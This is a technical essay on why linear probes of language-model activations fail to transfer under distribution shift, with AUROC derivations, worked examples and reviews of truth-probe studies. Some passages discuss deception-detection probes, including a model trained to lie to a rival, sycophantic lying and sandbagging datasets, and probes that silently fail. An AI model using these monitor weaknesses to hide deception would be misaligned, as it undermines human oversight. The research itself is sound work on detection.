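Suppose that, on the target questions, the scores of each class follow a normal distribution. Let δ be the mean activation of the questions that the model answered correctly minus the mean activation of those it got wrong, and let Σ₁ and Σ₀ be the covariance matrices of the two classes. Now draw one question at random from each class. The gap between their scores is also normal. Its mean is w·δ and its variance is wᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w, because the variances of independent quantities add up. AUROC is the chance that this gap is positive, so

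AUROC = Φ(w·δ / √(wᵀ(Σ₀ + Σ₁)w))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

This formula is a textbook result, but it assumes that scores are normally distributed. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, checked that assumption on three language models and 24 datasets. They measured the skewness and excess kurtosis of the scores within each class, which are both zero for a normal distribution. Skewness was within ±0.5 in 73% of cases, and excess kurtosis was within ±1 in 79%. Most of the extreme kurtosis came from one dataset about sycophantic lying. The formula should therefore be a fair approximation for most probes and a poor one for a few.

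Adding the same vector to every target activation leaves δ and both covariances unchanged, so AUROC stays the same. Label shift has no effect either, because the formula doesn't include the share of correct answers. AUROC falls when the gap between the class means along w shrinks or the spread within the classes along w grows. For example, if w·δ is 2 and the standard deviation of each class's scores doubles from 1 to 2, AUROC drops from 0.921 to 0.760.

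Accuracy also depends on the threshold t. With equal numbers in each class,

accuracy = ½Φ((m₁ − t)/s₁) + ½Φ((t − m₀)/s₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the mean scores of the two classes and s₁ and s₀ are their standard deviations.

### Four shifts and one probe

In a two-dimensional example, correct answers to the source questions centre on (1, 0) and incorrect ones on (−1, 0). The two classes are the same size, and each has the identity matrix as its covariance. The probe is w = (1, 0) with a threshold of 0. Then w·δ = 2 and the variance term is 2, so AUROC is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921 and accuracy is Φ(1) = 0.841.

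The table shows this probe applied to four invented targets that differ from the source only in their class means. The domain classifier column gives the accuracy of the best possible classifier, linear or not, with unlimited data.

| Target | Class means (correct; incorrect) | Fréchet distance from source | Best domain classifier | Probe AUROC | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | (1, 0); (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.921 | 0.841 |
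| Case A | (1, 5); (−1, 5) | 25 | 0.99 | 0.921 | 0.841 |
| Case B | (2.5, 0); (0.5, 0) | 2.25 | 0.68 | 0.921 | 0.651 |
| Case C | (0, 1); (0, −1) | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Case D | (−1, 0); (1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.079 | 0.159 |

In Case A, every activation moves by 5 along the second axis, as might happen with a new prompt template. Almost any test would detect the shift, but the probe gives that axis zero weight, so no score changes.

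In Case B, every activation moves by 1.5 along w. The order of the scores stays the same, but incorrect answers now centre on 0.5, above the threshold, and the probe classifies 69% of them as correct. Raising the threshold to 1.5 would restore accuracy to 0.841. This shift is easy to detect without labels, because the share of answers that the probe classifies as correct rises from 50% to 84%.

In Case C, the two classes separate along the second axis instead of the first, so the probe performs at chance. The overall mean is still (0, 0), so comparing means does not detect the shift, and a logistic regression trained to tell the splits apart would do no better than chance. The shift appears only in the covariance. For balanced classes, the total covariance is the average within-class covariance plus ¼δδᵀ, which here adds 1 to the variance along whichever axis separates the classes. The variances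 along the two axes therefore change from 2 and 1 to 1 and 2.

In Case C, the scores along the probe's own axis have a variance of 1 instead of 2. The KS statistic is only 0.10, which with 500 questions per split is significant at the 5% level but not at the 0.0042 level needed when running twelve tests.

In Case D, the labels are swapped. The probe ranks most pairs the wrong way round, and its AUROC is 1 − 0.921 = 0.079. The unlabelled activations have exactly the same distribution as before, so no test without labels can detect this shift, however many questions it uses. An exact Case D is probably rare, because whatever reverses the labels usually changes the text too. An exception is a change in the world, such as a new marathon record, which can reverse labels without changing the text.

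Both distance columns rank the four targets in the reverse order of harm.

Real shifts usually mix these simple cases. Adding Case A's movement to Case D, for example, would give a shift that is easy to detect and badly harms the probe. But distance alone is not evidence of whether a shift harms the probe.

Only Case A is a covariate shift. In Case A, as on the source, the chance that an answer is correct depends on the first entry alone. The other three cases change the relation between activation and label.

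Scores can also rise without any loss of accuracy. If the model answers 80% of the target questions correctly instead of 50%, and nothing else changes, the mean score rises by 0.6 and accuracy stays at 0.841. If both classes move by 0.6 along w instead, the mean score rises by the same amount but accuracy falls to 0.800. Raising the threshold by 0.6 restores accuracy to 0.841 in the second case but lowers it to 0.713 in the first. The variance of the scores is slightly lower in the first case (1.64 instead of 2), but using that difference to tell the cases apart requires knowing the shape of each class's score distribution.

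### Shifts in directions that the classifier ignores

Case A is an extreme example of a pattern that Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) measured in image classifiers in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The last step of such a classifier multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, and some directions in activation space barely affect the result. Zöngür et al. split the activations of ResNet-50, a standard image network, into a decisive part, which largely determines the output, and an ignored part of about the same average length. They then scored each image by how similar its activation was to those of training images, and measured how well the score separated familiar images from shifted ones.

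| Part of the activation used | AUROC, small shifts | AUROC, large shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive directions | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Whole activation | 0.718 | 0.878 |
| Ignored directions | 0.675 | 0.927 |

Large shifts were easiest to detect in the directions that the classifier ignores. Those directions were the worst for detecting small shifts, although none of the three worked well.

Zöngür and colleagues attribute this to training, which pushes activations towards the known classes along the decisive directions, even for unfamiliar images, and leaves the ignored directions much as they were at random initialisation. This explanation doesn't apply to a probe, because training a probe doesn't change the frozen language model it reads. But a linear probe ignores far more directions, since a probe with 4,096 entries has one decisive direction and 4,095 ignored ones.

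If a shift's direction were unrelated to w, its component along w would typically be 1/√4,096 = 1/64 of its length. A shift of 20 standard deviations, which any domain classifier would detect, would move the scores by about 0.3 standard deviations and lower the example probe's accuracy from 0.841 to 0.830. Real shifts probably affect the scores more, because w and the difference between two sets of questions both tend to follow directions in which questions vary a lot.

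The ignored directions also differ from the low-variance ones. When Zöngür and colleagues replaced them with the directions that the main principal components leave out, AUROC on large shifts fell from 0.927 to 0.716. A direction with no effect on the classifier's predicted probabilities overlapped heavily with the highest-variance component. The first axis of a PCA plot can therefore show a difference that doesn't affect the output.

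### How new wording or a new topic becomes concept shift

Rewording a question can cause concept shift for a linear probe, even though the true answer stays the same and the change looks like a covariate shift. This is because the probe keeps only one number, s, from each activation and discards the rest, r. The chance that an answer is correct given s, P(correct | s), is an average of P(correct | s, r) over the values of r that occur with that s. New wording or a new topic changes which values of r occur, so P(correct | s) can change even if P(correct | s, r) does not.

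In the early layers that Marks and Tegmark studied, for example, plain and negated statements separate in opposite directions. Suppose that true plain statements centre on a score of 1 and false ones on −1, that negated statements do the reverse, and that each group has a standard deviation of 1. The probe classifies 84% of plain statements correctly and 16% of negated ones. Its accuracy is therefore 77% if 10% of the statements are negated and 23% if 90% are, although each statement's activation and label stay the same.

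*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes a game in which this reversal is almost complete. The prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model has to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In ally prompts, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained on them could be tracking either. In rival prompts the two are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs against the two labels add up to one.

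Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit in rival prompts, while a probe trained on both kinds of prompt had 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing the prompts. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may simply read a stored copy of it.

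A second experiment used Llama-3.1-8B and 14 variants of the instructions. Jayabahu scored each variant with one frozen probe and with a probe refitted on that variant's ally prompts. On one variant, both probes scored perfectly on held-out ally prompts, but their AUROCs on rival prompts were 0.986 and 0.080. No search or validation split drawn from ally prompts could have shown which probe to keep. A domain classifier would presumably detect the change from "ally" to "rival" in the activations, but its result would be the same for both probes.

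The relation can also reverse within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. A prompt announcing "opposite day", followed by a few reversed answers, flipped the probe's scores. When they retrained the probe with opposite-day examples added to the training set, the prompt no longer flipped its scores.

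That probe still reversed after a conversation about whether the model is conscious, and after another in which the model makes claims about chakras. The right answers about consciousness are debatable, but those about chakras are less so. The probe reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, while its scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same. Checking it on general questions in the middle of a long conversation would therefore have missed the failure.

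Milder rewording can also make probes perform worse. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rewrote statements with typos, extra punctuation, negations and the word order of Yoda from Star Wars, and concluded that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance to the training text. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained a direction to detect dishonesty in five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. Its AUROC was at least 0.9997 on the original wording and between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions.

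Swapping a few words did about as much harm there as translating the question into another language and back. If the direction had tracked honesty with some sensitivity to style, swapping words should have done less harm. The direction seems instead to be tied to the exact wording of the fine-tuning data, so ordinary probes may be less fragile than this result suggests.

### Alignment between class directions

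Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for how far a probe transfers between two contexts. Let u_S be the difference between the class means in the source and u_T the same difference in the target. The quantity α is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Take a difference-of-means probe from the source, and put its threshold at the midpoint between the target class means. If the scores are roughly normal,

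target error ≈ Φ(−α‖u_T‖ / 2σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the target scores within a class. The reason is simple. Each class mean lies ‖u_T‖/2 from the midpoint, and only a fraction α of that distance is along the probe direction.

In the two-dimensional example, ‖u_T‖ is 2 and σ is 1, so the error is Φ(−α). It is 0.159 at α = 1, 0.309 at α = 0.5, 0.5 at α = 0 and 0.841 at α = −1. If the target classes were three times as far apart, the error at α = 0.5 would be 0.067. The same angle can therefore give a high or low error, depending on how well the target classes separate. In real activations σ also depends on the direction, which complicates comparisons between probes.

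The formula assumes the threshold has already been set for the target, so it leaves out the error added by keeping the old threshold. In Case B, α is 1 and the formula gives an error of 0.159, but the old threshold gives 0.349.

Yang and colleagues also show what makes the direction turn. Write s = ±1 for the label and c = ±1 for the context, for example plain or negated wording. The mean activation of each of the four groups is then

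m + s·a + c·b + s·c·g

Here b moves both classes together, a is the part of the class direction that the two contexts share, and g is the part that reverses between them. The class directions in the two contexts are 2(a + g) and 2(a − g). If a and g are perpendicular,

α = (‖a‖² − ‖g‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖g‖²)

Comparing the overall means of balanced splits gives b but no information about g. In Case A, b is large and g is zero. In Case C, a and g have equal lengths, and in Case D, a is zero.

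Research on negation uses the same decomposition under other names. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) puts each fact in four forms (true or false, plain or negated) and computes one truth direction for plain statements and one for negated ones. Their sum gives a general truth direction, corresponding to a, and their difference gives a polarity direction, corresponding to g. *Truth is Universal* (2024) found that the two truth directions lie in a two-dimensional subspace, and that models treat some statements, such as comparisons between two numbers, as neither plain nor negated.

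The relative size of the two parts depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the polarity direction explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general direction about 0.1. Treating these shares as squared lengths gives α ≈ −0.6, so a probe trained on plain statements at that layer should mostly rank negated ones backwards. By the middle layers, the general direction was dominant. A change of wording can therefore reverse a probe's ranking at one layer and do little harm at another.

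Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base models with versions further trained to be assistants. The models judged whether statements with and without negation were true. Probes decoded the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. The further training corrected this. So when a probe trained on plain statements fails on negated ones, the cause is more likely the probe's direction than a lack of information in the activations.

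*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that whether a probe fails on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. It trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. However, it counted any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation, and a probe at 0.55 would be of little practical use.

Direct evidence for the alignment formula is still limited. The formula closely matched the errors of a small network that Yang and colleagues trained on synthetic data. They also tested the last layer of Gemma 4 E2B on 18 pairs of languages, using a probe to distinguish words in one language from their translations in the other. Removing a nonlinear step just before that layer improved alignment for all 18 pairs. It improved or preserved probe transfer for 17 of them, but the average gain in accuracy was only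 about one percentage point.

More source data does not fix a poorly aligned direction. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) studies ridge regression, which predicts a number and penalises long weight vectors, when the true weights change between training and testing. In the paper's simplest setting, if the true weights keep their length but rotate by more than 60 degrees, more training data makes the predictions worse, and predicting zero every time would be better.

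The 60-degree limit applies to squared error. In the two-dimensional example, AUROC stays above 0.5 until the angle reaches 90 degrees. A related result may matter more for probes. If the change affects only low-variance directions, test error can fall and then rise as training data accumulate. This happens because a model makes little use of those directions until it has seen many examples. So a probe trained on 500 questions could transfer better than the same design trained on 10,000.

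### The Ben-David bound and the term that needs labels

Without its allowance for finite samples, the bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved is

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

where d is the divergence between the domains and λ is the combined error of the best single classifier, here called h*. The proof takes three steps.

1. On the target, the probe is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus as often as the probe and h* disagree.
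2. The rate at which two classifiers disagree can differ between source and target by at most ½d. This is how Ben-David and colleagues define d.
3. On the source, the probe and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so at most as often as their two error rates added together.

Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

For Case A, the source error is 0.159, ½d is 0.988 and λ is 0.317, which gives a bound of 1.46. For Case D, d is zero but λ is 1, because any classifier is wrong in the target as often as it is right in the source. The bound is 1.16. Neither bound is informative, because error rates cannot exceed 1, and the bound is larger for Case A, where the shift is harmless.

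Unlabelled data cannot replace the target labels needed to compute λ. In the example, λ is 0.317 with no shift and 1 with swapped labels. The unlabelled activations are the same in both cases, so any estimate based only on them must be the same too.

With a modest number of labelled target questions, a researcher can put an upper limit on λ by training one probe on source and target questions together and adding its error rates on held-out questions from each. The sum is an upper limit because the best single classifier can do no worse. In Case C, a probe along the diagonal (1, 1) has an error of 0.24 in both domains, so λ is 0.48. That probe has an AUROC of 0.841 in both domains, while the source probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on the target. In Case D, no single probe works in both domains.

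Assuming covariate shift doesn't remove the need for labels either. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) describe a finely divided line with source points at the odd positions, all labelled 0, and target points at the even positions, all labelled 1. No point is in both sets, so no point changes its label and the covariate shift assumption holds. A threshold classifier can barely separate the two sets, but a threshold classifier trained on the source labels gets nearly every target point wrong.

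Activation vectors have thousands of entries, so the same vector almost never occurs twice unless the prompt is identical. Even if P(y|h) stays the same, we can therefore infer little about new questions unless nearby activations also tend to have the same label. A small d and a small λ together are enough to guarantee successful learning, even without covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues prove that covariate shift with only one of the two small is not enough.

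### Importance weighting

Importance weighting tries to correct for covariate shift during training. It multiplies the penalty for each training question by

weight(h) = p_target(h) / p_source(h)

so that questions typical of the target count for more. If 10% of the training questions but 90% of users' questions are about geography, each geography question gets a weight of 9 and each of the others a weight of 1/9. For activations, a domain classifier can supply the weights. If it has trained on equal numbers from both splits and gives a training question a probability c of coming from the target, the weight is c/(1 − c). A question with c = 0.8 therefore gets a weight of 4.

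Importance weighting helps when the probe is too simple to fit the true relation everywhere. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) credits this result to Shimodaira, who showed in 2000 that weighting matters when, for example, fitting a straight line to a quadratic curve. If the model can represent the true relation, ordinary training is enough. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that an over-constrained model may fit well in only some regions, so it helps to choose the region where the target data lie.

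Suppose 10% of the training statements and 90% of the target statements are negated, and a difference-of-means probe reads a layer where true and false separate in opposite directions for negated and plain statements. If the training statements are unweighted, the plain ones dominate the averages and the probe classifies 23% of the target statements correctly. Weights of 9 for negated statements and 1/9 for plain ones reverse the probe direction and raise accuracy to 77%. The domain classifier can find these weights because the word "not" also changes the activations in other directions.

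Weighting doesn't help in any of the four cases. In Case A, the probe already fits the true relation. In the other three, the relation between activation and label has changed, and weighting adjusts how much each training question counts but doesn't correct its label.

Importance weights also have little effect on a probe that fits its training labels perfectly, which a linear probe can do whenever each activation has more entries than there are training questions. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that a flexible model separated two classes perfectly however they were weighted, and suggests that weighting works better with stronger regularisation. A difference-of-means probe avoids this problem because the weights always change the averages it uses.

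Weighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If the target has the same normal distribution as the source but its mean is Δ standard deviations away, n weighted questions are worth about n/exp(Δ²) unweighted ones. For 10,000 questions, a shift of one standard deviation in one direction leaves an effective sample of about 3,700, and the same shift in each of five directions leaves about 67. When a domain classifier separates two splits almost perfectly, as it often will when embeddings have thousands of entries, a handful of training questions receive nearly all the weight.

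Weighting can also make a good probe fail on the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe source points spread evenly between 0 and 1, labelled 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and 1 elsewhere. Among classifiers that predict 1 below a threshold and 0 above it, the best has its threshold at 0.7 and gets 10% of the source wrong. The target points all lie between 0.9 and 1. If they are labelled 1, as in the source, the unweighted classifier gets them all wrong and the weighted classifier gets them all right. If they are labelled 0, the results are reversed.

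Both versions have the same labelled source points and unlabelled target points, so it is impossible to tell from these points whether to use the weights. In this example, labelling one target point would be enough to decide.

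## Comparing probe directions across datasets

Plots, tests and distances compare where two sets of activations lie. Another diagnostic is to fit one probe on the source and a second on the target, then compare their directions. This can reveal a change that leaves the activations where they were. In Case D, where the labels swap and nothing else changes, the target probe points the opposite way from the source probe. However, fitting the target probe requires labelled target questions.

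### Cosine similarity

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors:

cos(w_A, w_B) = w_A·w_B / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

The cosine between two difference-of-means probe directions is the α in Yang and colleagues' formula for target error. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.1 is small but probably not due to chance.

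Standardising activations can distort the cosine similarity between probe directions. Suppose two probes have the same weights, (1, 1), on raw activations, but each standardises its input using its own training data. If the standard deviations are (1, 1) in one dataset and (1, 10) in the other, the stored weights are (1, 1) and (1, 10). Their cosine similarity is 0.77, although the probes rank examples identically. Dividing each stored weight by the corresponding standard deviation recovers the weights on raw activations, which can be compared directly.

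Sampling noise also pulls cosines towards zero. Suppose a researcher estimates the same difference of means twice, using separate questions, with n₁ correct and n₀ incorrect answers each time. The two estimates will have a cosine of about

S / (S + 1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

where S is the squared gap between the two class means divided by the total variance, as in Johnston and colleagues' measure. With S = 0.1 and 500 answers of each kind, the cosine is 0.96. With 25 of each kind, it is 0.56, even though the true direction is the same both times.

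*Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) computes a correctness direction from fifty labelled examples. It reports that the directions for different tasks are nearly orthogonal, and offers this as the reason that probes fail to transfer. With so few examples, noise could account for some of the near-orthogonality. Fitting two directions on random halves of one dataset would show how high a cosine similarity the sample size allows.

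The direction can also rotate clearly while barely reducing a probe's AUROC. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models. The paper then tested each probe, unchanged, on two successors of its base model, a chat model and a "distilled" model that developers had trained further on reasoning text from a stronger model. The difference between the class means rotated by 17° to 35° (cosines of 0.96 to 0.82). AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on prompts like those used to train the probes, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from another source.

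Based on rotation alone, the probes should have kept 82–86% of the available separation between the classes in the distilled models, but they kept 88–98%. Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, so a rotation of this size is normal when a model is trained further.

### Weighting by the covariance of the test data

Plain cosine similarity treats every direction in activation space equally, but activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Mahalanobis cosine similarity takes this into account by including the covariance matrix Σ of the target activations:

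cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) × √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Suppose the target activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 100 and 0.01. The probes w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10) have a plain cosine of (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98, so they look almost opposite. But the first coordinate contributes a term with a standard deviation of 10 to each score, and the second contributes one with a standard deviation of only 1. The weighted cosine is therefore (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, and the two probes rank the questions in almost the same order. If the variances are swapped and the probes are (10, 1) and (10, −1), the plain cosine is 0.98 and the weighted cosine is −0.98.

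The name is slightly confusing, because Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of Σ and this formula uses Σ itself. The distance uses the inverse because a gap between two activations is more surprising along a direction with little spread. This formula compares probe weights, and a weight has more effect on the score along a direction with a lot of spread.

The weighted cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the target questions. The covariance of those scores is w_AᵀΣw_B, and their variances are w_AᵀΣw_A and w_BᵀΣw_B; the probes' biases affect none of these. A researcher can therefore compute the weighted cosine by running both probes and correlating their scores, without building Σ, which has about 33.6 million distinct entries when activations have 8,192 dimensions.

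### The truthfulness spectrum

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, used the weighted cosine to explain why truth probes transfer between some domains and not others. They worked with ten datasets:

- Five contain true and false statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Gemini-3-Pro generated about 1,200 statements for each type except ethics, which has 4,000 short examples from an existing dataset.
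- One covers sycophantic lying. The model answers a science or maths question, then sees it again with the biography of an expert who favours a different answer. It counts as lying if it switches to the expert's answer. In the matched honest examples, the expert favours the model's original answer.
- One covers "expectation-inverted" lying. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the user's expectation and counts as a lie.
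- Three come from earlier work on deception, and cover insider trading, role-play and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance.

The main experiments used logistic regression probes on the average activation at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. Ying and colleagues chose this design because it transferred well between the five statement types, so the results on those types are slightly inflated. They replicated the key findings on smaller Llama and Qwen models.

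Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on any of the five statement types transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Probes trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the statement types. A score below chance makes sense because the expectation-inverted dataset labels true statements as lies.

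The weighted cosine between the source probe and a probe trained on the target predicted transfer AUROC with an R² of 0.98, meaning that a straight-line fit accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC. The plain cosine had an R² of 0.56 and was close to zero for most pairs of domains, whether or not the probe transferred. It was near zero for definitions and empirical facts, where transfer AUROC was 0.99, and also for sycophancy and definitions, where transfer AUROC was 0.60. Ying and colleagues attribute this to the data varying mainly along fewer than 200 of the 8,192 dimensions. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions hardly affect its scores, but they largely determine the plain cosine.

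A single probe trained on all ten domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe, so one direction can work for all ten. This doesn't show that the probe would work on an eleventh, because its training data included examples from every test domain.

Another experiment shows even more clearly that perpendicular directions can carry the same information. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions were all highly accurate across the domains, although the procedure makes them exactly perpendicular to one another. After removing 21 shared directions, some common to all the domains and some to only a few, they could still train probes that worked on one domain and performed near chance on most others. The "spectrum" in the paper's title refers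 to this range of general and specific truth directions in the same model.

Further training can move a model along this spectrum. Probes trained on factual statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The same change appeared in the Qwen models only with stronger regularisation, so it depends partly on how the researchers fit the probe.

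### How much of the 0.98 follows from algebra

Much of the R² of 0.98 follows from the definitions rather than from anything about language models. Let s be the gap between the two classes' mean source-probe scores on the target, in within-class standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, the source probe's AUROC is Φ(s/√2), the formula from the previous section.

Now suppose the target-trained probe separates the classes almost perfectly, so that its scores form two tight clumps, one for each label. Correlating the source probe's scores with those of the target-trained probe is then nearly the same as correlating them with the labels. With equal numbers in each class, that correlation is s/√(4 + s²). Both quantities depend only on s:

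| s | Weighted cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Both columns follow similar S-shaped curves, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. A line with a slope of 0.56 passes within 0.03 of every AUROC in the table. In their follow-up paper on the weighted cosine, Ying and colleagues prove that this linear relationship holds in general and derive the slope, 1/√π. They also confirm it on 24 datasets covering truthfulness, gender classification and standard language benchmarks, with an R² of at least 0.93 for every model and layer they tried. The R² for the plain cosine ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

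The match with theory depends on the target-trained probe separating the classes very widely. In the follow-up, the best direction always separated them by more than 20 standard deviations, and sometimes by more than 1,000. These figures come from the half of each target dataset used to fit the target probe. The 70B model's activations have more entries than any of those halves has examples, so a probe could have separated random labels too. On that half, the target-trained probe's scores are therefore close to a copy of the labels. The weighted cosine then measures how well the source probe's scores track the labels on that half, and the AUROC measures the same thing on the other half.

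Ying and colleagues point out that the method needs labelled target data to fit the reference probe and estimate the covariance. But anyone with those labels can run the source probe on the same questions and compute its AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is more useful for interpretation, because it shows that a near-zero plain cosine is poor evidence that two domains encode truth differently.

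The straight-line relationship does not always hold in ordinary situations. R² fell to 0.79 when the follow-up used a difference-of-means probe as the reference instead of logistic regression. On the language benchmarks, keeping only the variances of the entries and not their correlations cut R² from 0.936 to 0.002. Unequal classes also change the slope. If only 10% of the target answers are correct, an AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a weighted cosine of 0.29, compared with 0.45 when the classes are equal. Weighted cosines from targets with different success rates are therefore not comparable, and correctness data are often unbalanced.

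The weighted cosine can compare two source-trained probes on unlabelled target questions. Jayabahu's two probes looked equally good on ally prompts but had AUROCs of 0.986 and 0.080 on rival prompts. If the classes were balanced and the scores normally distributed, the correlation between the probes' scores on rival prompts was at most −0.21. Such a correlation would have shown that at least one probe was wrong, though not which one. A high correlation would be less informative, because two probes can fail in the same way.

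### Are the geometries of truth orthogonal?

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They used seven question-answering datasets to test probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct. TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA test general knowledge, SQuAD tests reading comprehension, BioASQ covers biology, and SVAMP and GSM8K contain maths problems. The models were Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and another language model judged their answers.

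Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets but did much worse between most other pairs. The cosine between probe directions was below 0.5 for most pairs but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and NQ, between which probes transferred well. Across pairs, the cosine had a correlation of 0.59 with how well a probe did compared with one trained on the target dataset.

Calling these directions orthogonal is an overstatement. A cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60°, and two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.01. The reported p-value for the correlation, 0.000038, is also too small. It matches a test on 42 independent points, one for each ordered pair of datasets, but the points come from only seven probes and each cosine appears twice.

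Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the activation's entries. The sets of entries overlapped by less than 15% for most pairs of tasks, and by more than 30% for TriviaQA and NQ. They interpret the low overlap as further evidence of separate geometries, but overlap can be low even when the task stays the same, because training often selects arbitrarily between entries that carry similar information. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, a 2026 study of hallucination probes, only four entries were among the 20 most useful in all five resamplings of the training data.

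Azizian and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from training on several tasks at once. A probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. They then used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted sum of the directions of six probes, one trained on each of the other datasets. This sum also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh dataset, so that dataset's best direction lay at least partly outside the space spanned by the other six. Replacing the linear probe with a mixture of 16 small neural networks did not help either.

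They conclude that models probably have several geometries of truth that are "irreconcilable and highly task-dependent". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* concludes that general and task-specific directions coexist, and that researchers have mistaken a failure to find general directions for proof that none exist.

The two papers' results differ less than their conclusions. When Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets, it performed only slightly worse than the task-specific probes, which resembles the all-domain result in the other paper. Both studies found a single direction that works reasonably well on every task in its training data, but neither shows that such a direction works on a task outside that data.

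They do differ over what the joint direction is. Azizian and colleagues found that adding the seven task-specific weight vectors worked about as well as training on all the data. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered, so the directions must be nearly orthogonal. On this view, a joint probe is a sum of separate detectors, each responding only weakly to the other tasks. The truthfulness paper partly allows for this by suggesting that its general directions may be sums of domain-specific ones. There would be no reason to expect a sum of separate detectors to work on a new kind of question, as there would be with a truly general direction.

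The tasks may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Five of the ten truthfulness datasets consist of simple prepared statements, whereas Azizian and colleagues used the models' own answers, including solutions to maths problems. The models' own answers are the closer match for probes that predict correctness. Azizian and colleagues also suggest that transfer probably fails because activations from different tasks form separate clusters on a t-SNE plot. But separate clusters alone don't explain the failure, since in Case A the two sets of activations lie far apart and the probe's performance doesn't drop.

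The layer matters too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured AUROCs close to 0 on negated statements between layers 4 and 10, which is the reversal expected from the polarity direction in early layers. A researcher should therefore measure the cosine between two tasks' probe directions at the layer where the probe is applied.

### Hallucination probes and six transfer pairs

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compared class-mean differences instead of fitted weights. It used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and three datasets that include both factual and hallucinated answers: TruthfulQA, HaluEval and FaithDial. Regularised logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.952. Projecting the activations onto the difference between the class means gave 0.834.

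When Lee and colleagues removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, the AUROC of unregularised logistic regression fell from 0.928 to 0.499. They take this as evidence that the direction is necessary, but the drop is almost guaranteed because removing the direction gives the two classes the same mean. The gap between the classes' mean scores is then zero for every linear probe, and the AUROC formula gives 0.5. Logistic regression's higher score on the full activations shows that the other directions also help, because they let the probe cancel noise.

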